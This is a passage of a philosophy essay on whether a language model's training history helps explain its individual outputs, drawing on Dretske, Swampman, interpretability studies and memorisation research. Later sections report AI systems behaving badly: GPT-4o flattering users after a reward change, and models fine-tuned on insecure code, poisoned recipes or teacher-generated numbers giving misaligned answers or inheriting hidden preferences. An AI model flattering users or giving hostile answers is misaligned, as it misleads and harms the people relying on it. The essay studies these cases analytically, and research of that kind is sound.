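Dretske's theory implies that this explanation is false. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* reports that he defined reasons as the "content-possessing mental states" that we use to explain one another's behaviour. He also held that a state has content only once learning has given it a function. Learning has given the double's states no functions, so they have no content, and the double has no reasons for going to the kitchen.

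According to Zheng's *Why is Swampman not a zombie?*, Dretske himself used the Swampman story in 2001, in a work on whether a mind must have a history. His earlier essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* suggests why he wasn't troubled by the conclusion. *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes a passage in which he denies that minds must be something one could put together in a basement. A Rembrandt or a hundred-dollar bill made there might look genuine, but "it will not be the real thing", because only the right person or office can make one.

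The comparison with money shows that the view is coherent. Two pieces of paper can be exactly alike even though only one is money, because of where each came from. If belief is like money in this way, Fred and his double can have identical brains even though only Fred has beliefs.

But the comparison also raises a problem for the view. Fred's double does everything that Fred would have done, just as a counterfeit quarter works a vending machine. If the double's flatmate expects him to get up when he hears about the beer, the expectation will be right every time, although on Dretske's account it rests on a belief and a desire that the double doesn't have. This should presumably affect how we think about Fred, since his reasons seemed to be what made his behaviour predictable.

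Dretske can answer that the double is predictable because he is like Fred, and that Fred is the way he is because of what he has learned. That explains why the same predictions work for both, but only because we know whose double he is. Someone who had never heard of Fred and met the double for the first time tonight could predict just as well that he would go to the kitchen.

A second problem concerns people's knowledge of their own reasons. Dretske wanted to preserve Fred's authority about why he went to the kitchen. The double would claim that authority just as confidently, but his words would express no belief. Fred can't tell by introspection that he isn't such a double, so his authority about his reasons depends on a fact about his past that he has to take on trust.

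The loss may be temporary, because if the double goes on living in the flat, he will start to learn, and on Dretske's theory some of his states will then acquire functions and content. This makes the conclusion less drastic but rather odd, since the double might go to the fridge on Monday for no reason and on Friday because he thinks there is a beer in it, without anyone, including him, noticing a change. Paul Noordhof proposed that content depends partly on a state's intrinsic properties, which a double would share from the start. Dretske denied that this gives a better account of how content explains behaviour.

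### Whether it is only a question of words

If everyone agrees about what the double's nerve cells do, the remaining dispute may seem to be only about whether to use the word "belief". Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, takes this suspicion seriously. The philosopher William James once heard some campers argue about whether a man had gone round a squirrel that kept the trunk of a tree between them. In one sense he had, because he had been north, east, south and west of it, and in another he hadn't, because the squirrel had faced him throughout. The two usually go together, so the ordinary meaning of "go round" didn't settle the matter. Ancestry, learning, inner wiring and dealings with the world also usually go together in people who think, but Swampman has the wiring without the past.

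Millikan argues that the past matters here because of how science generalises. We can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog because frogs are alike for a reason, including gene copying and continued natural selection. Humans form a group for the same kind of reason. Swampman is like Davidson because their inner structures are the same, but he is not a member of the human species. Humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and therefore Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts this inference but denies that there is any empirical connection between humans in general and Swampman. Therefore, no single science covers both, and human psychology does not apply to him.

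Millikan also holds that nothing in Swampman has a purpose, because none of his organs evolved to do anything. His brain can't work properly or improperly, and so he thinks neither truly nor falsely. This goes further than Dretske's argument, which depends on what an individual has learned. Someone with ordinary human parents would belong to the human species even if his neural connections came from severe electric shocks instead of learning. Millikan thinks that he too would lack something, because only a thinker's history can determine what his thoughts refer to.

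This is a good reason to exclude Swampman from biological generalisations about a species, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that Fred's double went to the kitchen because he thought there was a beer there. The flatmate only wants to know why the man in the chair got up, and what he knows about the man's present state is enough to explain it.

Fred's history may help explain his acts even if his double also has reasons. A barn can burn down because someone dropped a match, although lightning could have started the same fire. In the same way, learning can be part of why Fred goes to the kitchen, although a bolt of lightning produced the same disposition in his double. But if the double has reasons too, then when we say that someone went to the kitchen because he thought there was a beer there, we can't be referring to what he once learned. Dretske can avoid this conclusion only by denying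 that the double has any reasons, and his main grounds for denying it come from his own theory of belief.

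## Explaining one output of a trained model without its training

Engineers can list every connection in a large language model, a neural network that continues a piece of text, and they can make an exact copy of it. Nobody can do either with Fred's brain, and the lightning that made his double was imaginary. The strengths of the model's connections, called weights, are numbers in a file. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed when people use the finished model. Anyone who has the file can inspect the weights, change some of them or copy them all.

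This gives Dretske's critics a better example than the rat, because engineers can record a model's whole state when it produces an output.

### How a model produces a token

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and produces one more token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes how. For each token in the context, the model keeps a long list of numbers. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token it is. Later layers add the results of further calculations, some of which use information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses a fixed set of weights to turn the list for the latest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

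A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the network again to get the next one. If it always picks the most probable token, the choice is not random. More often it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.10 comes up about one time in ten.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes one way to make the draw. For each token, the software generates a random number, called noise, from a Gumbel distribution. It adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose only two answers are possible, A with a probability of 0.90 and B with 0.10. Using the logarithms of these probabilities as scores gives A −0.11 and B −2.30. If the noise is 0.30 for A and 1.20 for B, the totals are 0.19 and −1.10, and the software picks A. If the noise for B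 is 2.80 instead, B's total is 0.50 and the software picks B. It picks B only if B's noise exceeds A's by more than 2.20, which happens in one draw in ten.

As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, each token is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the model and the noise:

token = f(context, weights, noise)

Training does not appear in this equation, and the weights screen it off from the output:

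P(token | weights, context, training) = P(token | weights, context)

The rat's wiring screened off its training in the same way only because the example simplified the rat. Nobody can measure all of a real rat's wiring, and the wiring changes, since each press that brings food may strengthen the connection a little. A finished model's weights, by contrast, don't change as it produces outputs. Different computers may round the numbers slightly differently, but those differences come from the computer rather than the training.

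Researchers can also separate the effect of the weights from the effect of random sampling. *Break Step* (2026) reports an experiment on a small language model that researchers had retrained for three generations, replaying the same sampling noise. When all the samples shared a random seed, the number that determines the noise, one phrase appeared in every sample. When each request had its own seed, the phrase still opened 46% of the samples. So the weights strongly favoured the phrase, but it appeared every time only because of the shared noise. To find this out, the researchers had to run the same weights with different noise, but they didn't need to examine how the weights had been trained.

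### When the less likely answer comes up

Suppose people ask the model the same question a hundred times, and it gives answer B about ten times. As with the trials on which the trained rat didn't press, the weights, the context and the training can't explain why B came up on the seventh run and A on the eighth, because only the noise differed between the two runs.

B's 10% chance explains how B could come up at all, and why B comes up more often than an answer with a chance of one in a thousand. It doesn't explain why B came up rather than A. The probabilities were the same on the eighth run, when A came up, and a fact that holds whichever answer appears can't explain why one appeared instead of the other.

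In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had been deliberately trained to have certain habits, including adding irrelevant civic advice. After the model had listed top law schools for a user, they sampled 50 continuations from the same point. In 42% of them the model advised the user to call 911 if they witness a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. The training helps explain why the model followed a list of law schools with civic advice, but not why a particular user got the advice about 911 rather than the advice about voting.

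Even so, we can ask what would have happened on a single run if the noise had been the same but something else had been different. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which token A has a probability of 60% and the draw selects it. If a change to the context had raised this to 70%, the same noise would still have selected A. Now suppose the draw selected B, which had a probability of 10%, and a different wording of the question would have lowered this to 1%. In our two-answer example, only a tenth of the draws that gave B would still have given it with the other wording. So the wording very probably made a difference on this run, although it doesn't explain why B came up here and A on the next run.

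*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this method to changes in the model itself. It replays the noise behind a sentence to work out what the altered model would have produced. The calculation requires both versions of the model, but it doesn't matter whether training or an engineer produced them.

### From Dallas to Austin

So far the weights have been a single term in an equation, and "the weights and the context made Austin probable" explains little. The critics' case is stronger if someone can show what happens inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it first identified the state or had memorised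 a similar sentence.

A network's own units are hard to interpret because each typically takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a replacement model, in which 30 million "features" stand in for most of these units. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers can often label one from the texts that activate it. The replacement doesn't match the original exactly, so they added corrections for each prompt. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. They then traced which features affected which others and the output, removed the unimportant ones, and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, explains one output from one prompt.

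In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together with the Texas features, these raised the score of "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

Because the graph described the replacement model and not Claude itself, the researchers tested it by changing the activity of features in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Claude produced the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it produced words that weren't capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found features for California. When they activated those features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones,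 Claude completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

The model's output was "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the Texas features were active. With the California features in their place, the output would have been different. This explanation doesn't mention training. Even the label "Texas" came from the feature's present activity on texts from public datasets. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has defended experiments of this kind as a way to explain how a network processes information, which observing its behaviour alone can't do.

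However, Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. So for most outputs, we have reason to think an explanation in terms of present structure exists, but we can't yet give it.

### Later tests of the method

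Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found further support for the Dallas result in *ADAG*, which automated the grouping and labelling of a network's parts. They traced the ordinary neurons of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and recovered groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. They also note that researchers working by hand had found very similar two-step circuits in other models.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried 100 prompts of the same type on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Half required the model to identify a US state as a middle step, and half a country. Their automated method found features for this step in 97 cases, and they found them by hand in two more. Suppressing the features made the right answer less probable and amplifying them made it more probable, even on prompts that the model had originally got wrong.

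*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a version of the swap on newer Claude models. In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates show that the middle step often affects the answer, but in many trials the swap didn't have the predicted effect.

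Other researchers have questioned the tracing tool. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small artificial network whose workings were known, a replacement of the kind used for Claude can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations, producing the right outputs through the wrong steps. A LessWrong post on the same research adds preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Because this error removes intermediate steps, it seems to cast more doubt on the direct connection from Dallas to Austin than on the step through Texas. The California swap also changed the original model's output, so the evidence for the Texas step doesn't rest on the replacement alone.

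Another of the Anthropic results is more disputed. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and changing them there changed how the line ended. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four much smaller open models and didn't find it. In one test he replaced the network's whole internal state at the line break with its state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he made no replacement.

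Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did find rhyme planning in some open models, and they argue that it appears as models get larger. Size can't be the only factor, because in *What's the plan?* Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could steer the rhyme from the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large. Two models can therefore complete a couplet equally well for different reasons. This makes it harder to generalise from one traced output to another, but it doesn't count against explaining an output by the structure of the model that produced it.

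### Instructions earlier in the conversation

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes applies to a model whose weights no longer change. Suppose a user begins a conversation by asking for a one-sentence answer whenever she mentions a deadline. Forty messages later, she mentions one and the model answers in one sentence. Her mention of the deadline is the triggering cause, and her instruction is a structuring cause, even though she gave it after training ended.

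*Verbalizable Representations* shows how an earlier sentence can change a model's response to a later one. The researchers gave a model the same short passage after one of two questions, which asked for either the next word or the next word's part of speech. The passage called for an adjective, and the model answered both questions correctly. But the word "adjective" appeared in the internal representations they examined only after the second question, at three places in the passage. Since the passage was identical in both cases, the question must have made the difference.

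The rat's training is over and only its effects remain, but the text of an instruction is still in the context when the user mentions the deadline, and the network can use it again for every token of the answer. If the software dropped that text to save space, the instruction would normally stop having any effect. This difference helps the critics, because we can explain the short answer by what is in the context now, regardless of who typed the instruction or when.

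Explaining an output without the model's training requires the whole context, not just the model's state at its latest tokens. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes tests of models given a record of observations in context. Two records can support the same answer but differ in how firmly they support it against new evidence. In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the answer from a record of 64 observations carried as much weight as about 21 observations. The researchers then copied the internal state at the record's last one or four positions into another context. The answer there carried the weight of only about two observations, the same as without the copying. We therefore could not predict how the model would respond to new evidence from its state at the end of the record alone.

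Training still matters in the deadline example, because an untrained network wouldn't follow instructions at all. But the same model usually gives five sentences, so the instruction, rather than the training, explains why the user got only one.

### Models that remember or keep learning

Some systems keep notes from one conversation to the next. Suppose a user says in March that she is a vegetarian, and the system saves this as a note. In October she asks for a recipe, the system adds the note to the context, and the model suggests lentils. The March conversation is a structuring cause of this suggestion, but it affects the output only through the note. If the system had saved the same note by mistake after a conversation with someone else, the model would have been just as likely to suggest lentils.

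A model whose weights go on changing while people use it is more like the rat. Its output on Friday may differ from its output to the same prompt on Monday because of what happened on Wednesday. "The weights" then no longer refers to a single set of numbers, and we have to specify the weights at the time, W_t:

P(token | W_t, context, history) = P(token | W_t, context)

So the present state still screens off the past. The practical difference is that someone has to save W_t before the next change. If nobody does, a record of what the model learned on Wednesday may be the best remaining evidence of why it produced Friday's output. Wednesday's learning is also a natural explanation of why the output changed between Monday and Friday. In a model with fixed weights, the output could change only if the context, the settings or the noise changed.

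### Identical weights with different pasts

We can now return to Fred's double. Copying a model is routine. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a program can pass on a model's weights by copying its file, without any training. Weights can also be written directly. In one task in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a language model writes out a network's weights, and any weight it omits stays at zero. Nobody can yet write out billions of weights and match a trained model exactly, but suppose an engineer did.

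The trained original, a copy of its file and the engineer's version would then have identical weights. Given the same prompt and noise, all three would complete the sentence about Dallas with "Austin". A researcher who traced the output would find the same Texas features in each model, and replacing these with the California features would produce "Sacramento" every time.

Dretske didn't discuss language models of this kind, so we have to apply his account to them. It covers the original model only if training counts as a kind of recruitment. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training does something similar, because a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the model's errors during training. But the first stage of training usually rewards a model only for predicting missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes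 that it is hard to find in this a function that concerns the world and not just text. On this view, the Texas features might have the function of indicating that a text is about Texas, but not of indicating anything about the state itself. Later training that rewards true answers may supply a function that concerns the world.

If the original's features have functions, Dretske would probably say the copy's do too, even though his account concerns what an individual has learned and the copy itself has learned nothing. Companies run their models from copies of a file, often on many computers at once, so if copying removed the functions, almost no model in use would have any. The copy's weights also depend on the training, since different training would have given both models different weights. Fred's double doesn't depend on Fred's past in this way.

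The engineer's version is more like the thermostat. If she connected the Texas features with "Austin" because she knew what they indicated, the structuring explanation of the output depends on her knowledge and purposes. Dretske would say that the same output has a different explanation in this model than in the original. If she had typed the numbers at random and matched the original by luck, he would probably deny that the features represented anything, as he did with Swampman. Nicholas Shea's theory of function is less demanding. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea holds that functions can come from design and stabilisation as well as learning, so the engineer's design could give the features a function of their own.

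The critics would probably give the same explanation for all three models. Horgan asked about the particular occasion, and the prompt, the weights and the noise are the same in each case. Ludwig could adapt his example of the five-minute-old person and argue that if we explained the original's output by what its internal states represent, we would hardly stop on learning that an engineer had written the weights five minutes ago. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) offers a theory of content that fits this response, on which what a structure represents depends on which algorithm, if any, the system is carrying out. Models with identical weights carry out the same calculations, so on this theory their pasts give us no reason to assign them different contents.

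I think the critics are right about what happens between the prompt and the output, because that process is the same in all three models. The models differ in what they would have produced if the past had been different. If the training texts had all named Houston as the capital of Texas, the original and the copy would probably have completed the sentence with "Houston", while the engineer's version would still have completed it with "Austin", provided she had written the same numbers. But if someone only asks why one of these models produced "Austin" and not "Houston", we can point to the connection in its weights between Texas, capitals and Austin. As with the rat, the past adds to the explanation only if they also ask where that connection came from.

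## What training history adds to the explanation of one output

The Dallas example is an easy case for the critics, because a model could learn that Austin is the capital of Texas from almost any large collection of English text. Other outputs depend much more on a particular training history, and it is harder to believe that the weights and the context explain everything about them.

### Passages copied from a book

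A model given the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* might continue with the rest of the chapter, word for word. An explanation in terms of the weights could in principle account for every token, but it would leave out J. K. Rowling, so the match between the output and her book would look like an extraordinary coincidence.

Outputs like this do occur. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each point they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities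 of the separate tokens, each given all the text before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product is usually tiny. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the Harry Potter book, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. The researchers then gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Their method of choosing tokens was deterministic, so sampling noise played no part.

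To check how likely such a match would be without training on the book, the researchers also ran the test on books published after Meta had finished collecting Llama 3.1's training data. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 continuations had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated.

The weights explain the model's output, but only the training connects that output with Rowling's book. Similarly, if two pupils hand in the same essay, a complete account of the second pupil's brain as he wrote would explain every word on his page, but not why the first pupil's page has the same words. To explain the match, we also need to know that he copied her essay, or that they both copied a third.

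The critics can rightly reply that the match follows from the weights together with the text of the book, and that the remaining question, why the weights favour that text, is about where a disposition came from. But someone who asks why tonight's output matches the book is asking about one output, and she can't get a satisfactory answer without the training history.

A match between a model's output and a passage in a book requires some causal path from the passage to the model's weights, but that path needn't run through a copy of the book. Phi 4, whose developers hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These parts were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible. The model had very probably learned them from other sources.

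Training on a book also doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. Books3 also contains *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, but the passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered only 0.38% of it. For Llama 1 65B, an earlier model that Meta also trained on Books3, such passages covered 25% of the Harry Potter book. Larger models tend to memorise more, and popular books have passages that many other texts repeat, but researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another. The fact that Meta trained the model on the book therefore explains why the match isn't a coincidence, but not why the model can recite Rowling's book and not Kadrey's.

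### Flattering replies and goblins

A chapter of Harry Potter would be a very surprising output from a model that had not been trained on the book, but most outputs would be much less surprising without their particular training history. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Suppose that on 26 April a user wrote that he was leaving his job to sell ice sculptures, and the model called this a brilliant plan.

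OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind such replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

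Even if that assessment is right, the user might have received the same praise from the earlier version. Let the probability of praise for this plan be 20% before the update and 60% after it. These figures are invented. If the update never turned praise into criticism, the share of the new version's praise that depended on the update is

(p_after − p_before) / p_after = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

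How much a piece of training explains about a single output depends on how likely that output would have been without it. The update probably made the difference to this reply, but there is a one-in-three chance that the user would have received the same reply anyway. For a page of Harry Potter, p_before is almost zero, so the share is almost one.

Anyone with both versions' weights could estimate this share without knowing anything about thumbs-up ratings, so the critics can fairly say that the calculation compares two present structures. But the earlier version is the right one to compare because of the training history, which also explains how the two came to differ.

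OpenAI stopped the flattery by first changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts in the context, and then restoring the earlier version of the model. It could do both without knowing which reward signal was responsible. To avoid repeating the problem, though, it needed some idea of what had gone wrong in training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, promised changes to both training techniques and system prompts. The company also said that what ChatGPT remembered about a user sometimes made the flattery worse, so a particular reply may have depended as much on the user's saved notes as on the new reward.

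OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a later case with better evidence. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. The context explained part of this difference, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language.

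To explain the rest, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with those words. As mentions of the creatures rose under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further because it used some of the models' own outputs as examples to imitate.

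GPT-5.5 is the best example for the view that training history helps explain particular outputs. OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. If it tells a programmer that there is a little goblin in her date-handling code, nothing she wrote accounts for the word. Tracing the output through the weights might show what made "goblin" more probable than "bug", but not why a coding assistant had that preference. It had the preference because OpenAI had rewarded playful metaphors when training the Nerdy personality, which it has since retired.

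The user's request is enough to explain other mentions of goblins, such as when someone asks for monsters to put in a fantasy game. Similarly, OpenAI found that most of its models' uses of "frog" were legitimate. The reward explains why goblins became common, but we have to look at the context of a particular mention before we can say whether the reward influenced it much.

### The same code for different reasons

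OpenAI studied training that had already happened. Training copies of one model on different data is a better way to find out what each piece of training does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant, asked for help with ordinary code, supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call such harmful or hostile answers misaligned.

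The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that an assistant that supplies insecure code on request needn't have bad intentions, whereas one that inserts it unasked probably does. So the effect of the code depended on what came before it in the training examples, much as the effect of a lever press on the rat depended on whether the light was on.

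The contrast is less sharp than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a request for help with class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%, but it was only 0.3% in GPT-4o. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also found a small amount of misalignment after adding a sentence about teaching a class on cybersecurity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes from results like these that the control is "a graded quantity, not a floor".

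The main effect isn't universal either. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in only one.

These experiments show that a tendency depends on training, at least in some models. Single answers can depend on it too. Copies trained on secure code almost never praise Nazis, so p_before is close to zero, and nearly every answer that praises Nazis from the model trained on insecure code depends on that training. But, as with the advice about calling 911, the training can't explain why one user got such an answer and the next user who asked the same question didn't.

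The insecure code doesn't fully explain which questions get the bad answers, either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' activations (the numbers a network calculates as it processes a prompt) from before the narrow training to partly predict how aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. A misaligned answer to a particular question may therefore also depend on much earlier training.

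In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish and contained something poisonous, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user wrote that he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when he wrote that he was bored on a fishing trip. The critics can explain a misaligned answer by the word "fishing" and the model's weights, but they can't explain why fishing has this effect without mentioning the recipes.

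Researchers can also produce this kind of misalignment without such training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does so by steering, or altering a network's activations directly as it runs. So although the poisoned recipes explain the answer about the fishing trip, a similar answer from another model might have a different explanation.

### A preference passed on through numbers

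In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues described training data that gives no clue to the behaviour it produces. Nief, Fu and colleagues used much the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

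The student never received the instruction about the animal, and a person who read its training data would find only numbers. To explain the student's answer by its history, we have to look beyond the data to the model that produced it.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different random starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that teacher and student must connect the same slight shift in the numbers with the same preference, which two networks will do only if they start out very similar. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer, though much weaker, between small models with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The student named the animal more often than every control student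 in only 19% of these runs, compared with 97% when teacher and student were the same model. The median gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3.

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got the effect without LoRA in one small model, so LoRA doesn't seem to be necessary. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in their Pythia models. Much of what passed from teacher to student in those models was therefore a preference for certain numbers.

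The student's answers also depend heavily on the context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the teacher's animal was the wolf. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%. If that is the right comparison in both cases, the training made the difference to about 82% of the wolf answers given with the prompt, but to only 31% of those given without it. The student had the same weights and the same history both times, so we can't tell how much its training explains about one answer without knowing the context of that answer.

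### What a finished model can hide

Naomi Saphra (2023) argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers who study only finished models may misunderstand what they find. She compares them to Europeans who thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was being hospitable. Considering how the cuckoo's habit evolved made it clear that the bird was being tricked. A neural network may likewise contain side effects that never had a use, or leftovers from earlier in training that resemble the human tailbone. A researcher who finds a neat pattern in the network may wrongly assume that it has a function.

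This could spoil the explanation of a single output, but a researcher can check by changing the pattern. If the output stays the same, that is some evidence that the pattern played no part in producing it, whatever the pattern's origin. Saphra replies that such changes can put a network into states it would never normally enter, where it may behave erratically. An altered output therefore doesn't prove that the pattern normally has the role being tested. This is a problem for experiments like the one with the California features, although erratic behaviour seems unlikely to produce "Sacramento" by chance.

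Saphra says that causal claims need such experiments even when we know the training history, and that we can establish some simple facts about a finished model without looking at its training. She proposes repeating an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints suggest that a model's habits of writing insecure code and giving hateful answers came from separate changes, though in the finished model they might look like results of a single one. In one run, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. However, Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for the narrow training and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training error. The last part of the skill may therefore be difficult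 to acquire without the misalignment.

The checkpoints help by showing how the finished model probably works. If the two habits have separate mechanisms, both are in the finished weights. In such cases the training history is evidence about the model's present structure, and that structure explains the output.

In Saphra's own example, by contrast, she and her colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the models fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The researchers suspected that some runs had become trapped in one kind of solution, but those runs might only have been slower. Checkpoints showed that the models most typical of each cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster. The researchers wanted to know why the models had turned out differently, and the course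 of training was itself the explanation.

### Training runs that differ only in their seed

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same collection of text.

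By most measures the seed made little difference. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through similar phases at about the same time. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had a sudden jump in training error.

Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured how often models with different seeds chose the same option on multiple-choice questions, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

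κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On two science tests it settled at about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. They can still have similar overall scores while making mistakes on different questions.

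An ordinary description of a model's training often can't explain a particular output. For example, the text a small model was trained on may explain why it gets about half the questions on a test right, but not why it chose option C on question 17, since another model trained on the same text chose B. A complete history would explain that choice, but it would have to include the random starting weights and the order of the data. Hardly anyone could learn more from such a history than from the finished weights.

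The larger models in use today presumably agree more often on easy questions, if only because they get more of them right. But three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned in one run and not in the other, which used a different seed. Methods that trace outputs to training examples estimate how much particular examples changed the probability of one answer, so they could provide a more useful history than a one-line description or a complete record.

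The broad training history explains a recited chapter or a goblin in a programming answer much better. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 70B with another seed, a few passages would probably have differed, but it would be surprising if the model had not memorised most of the same book. A history explains one output best when small changes to the rest of the training would have left that output much the same.

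### When history is only evidence

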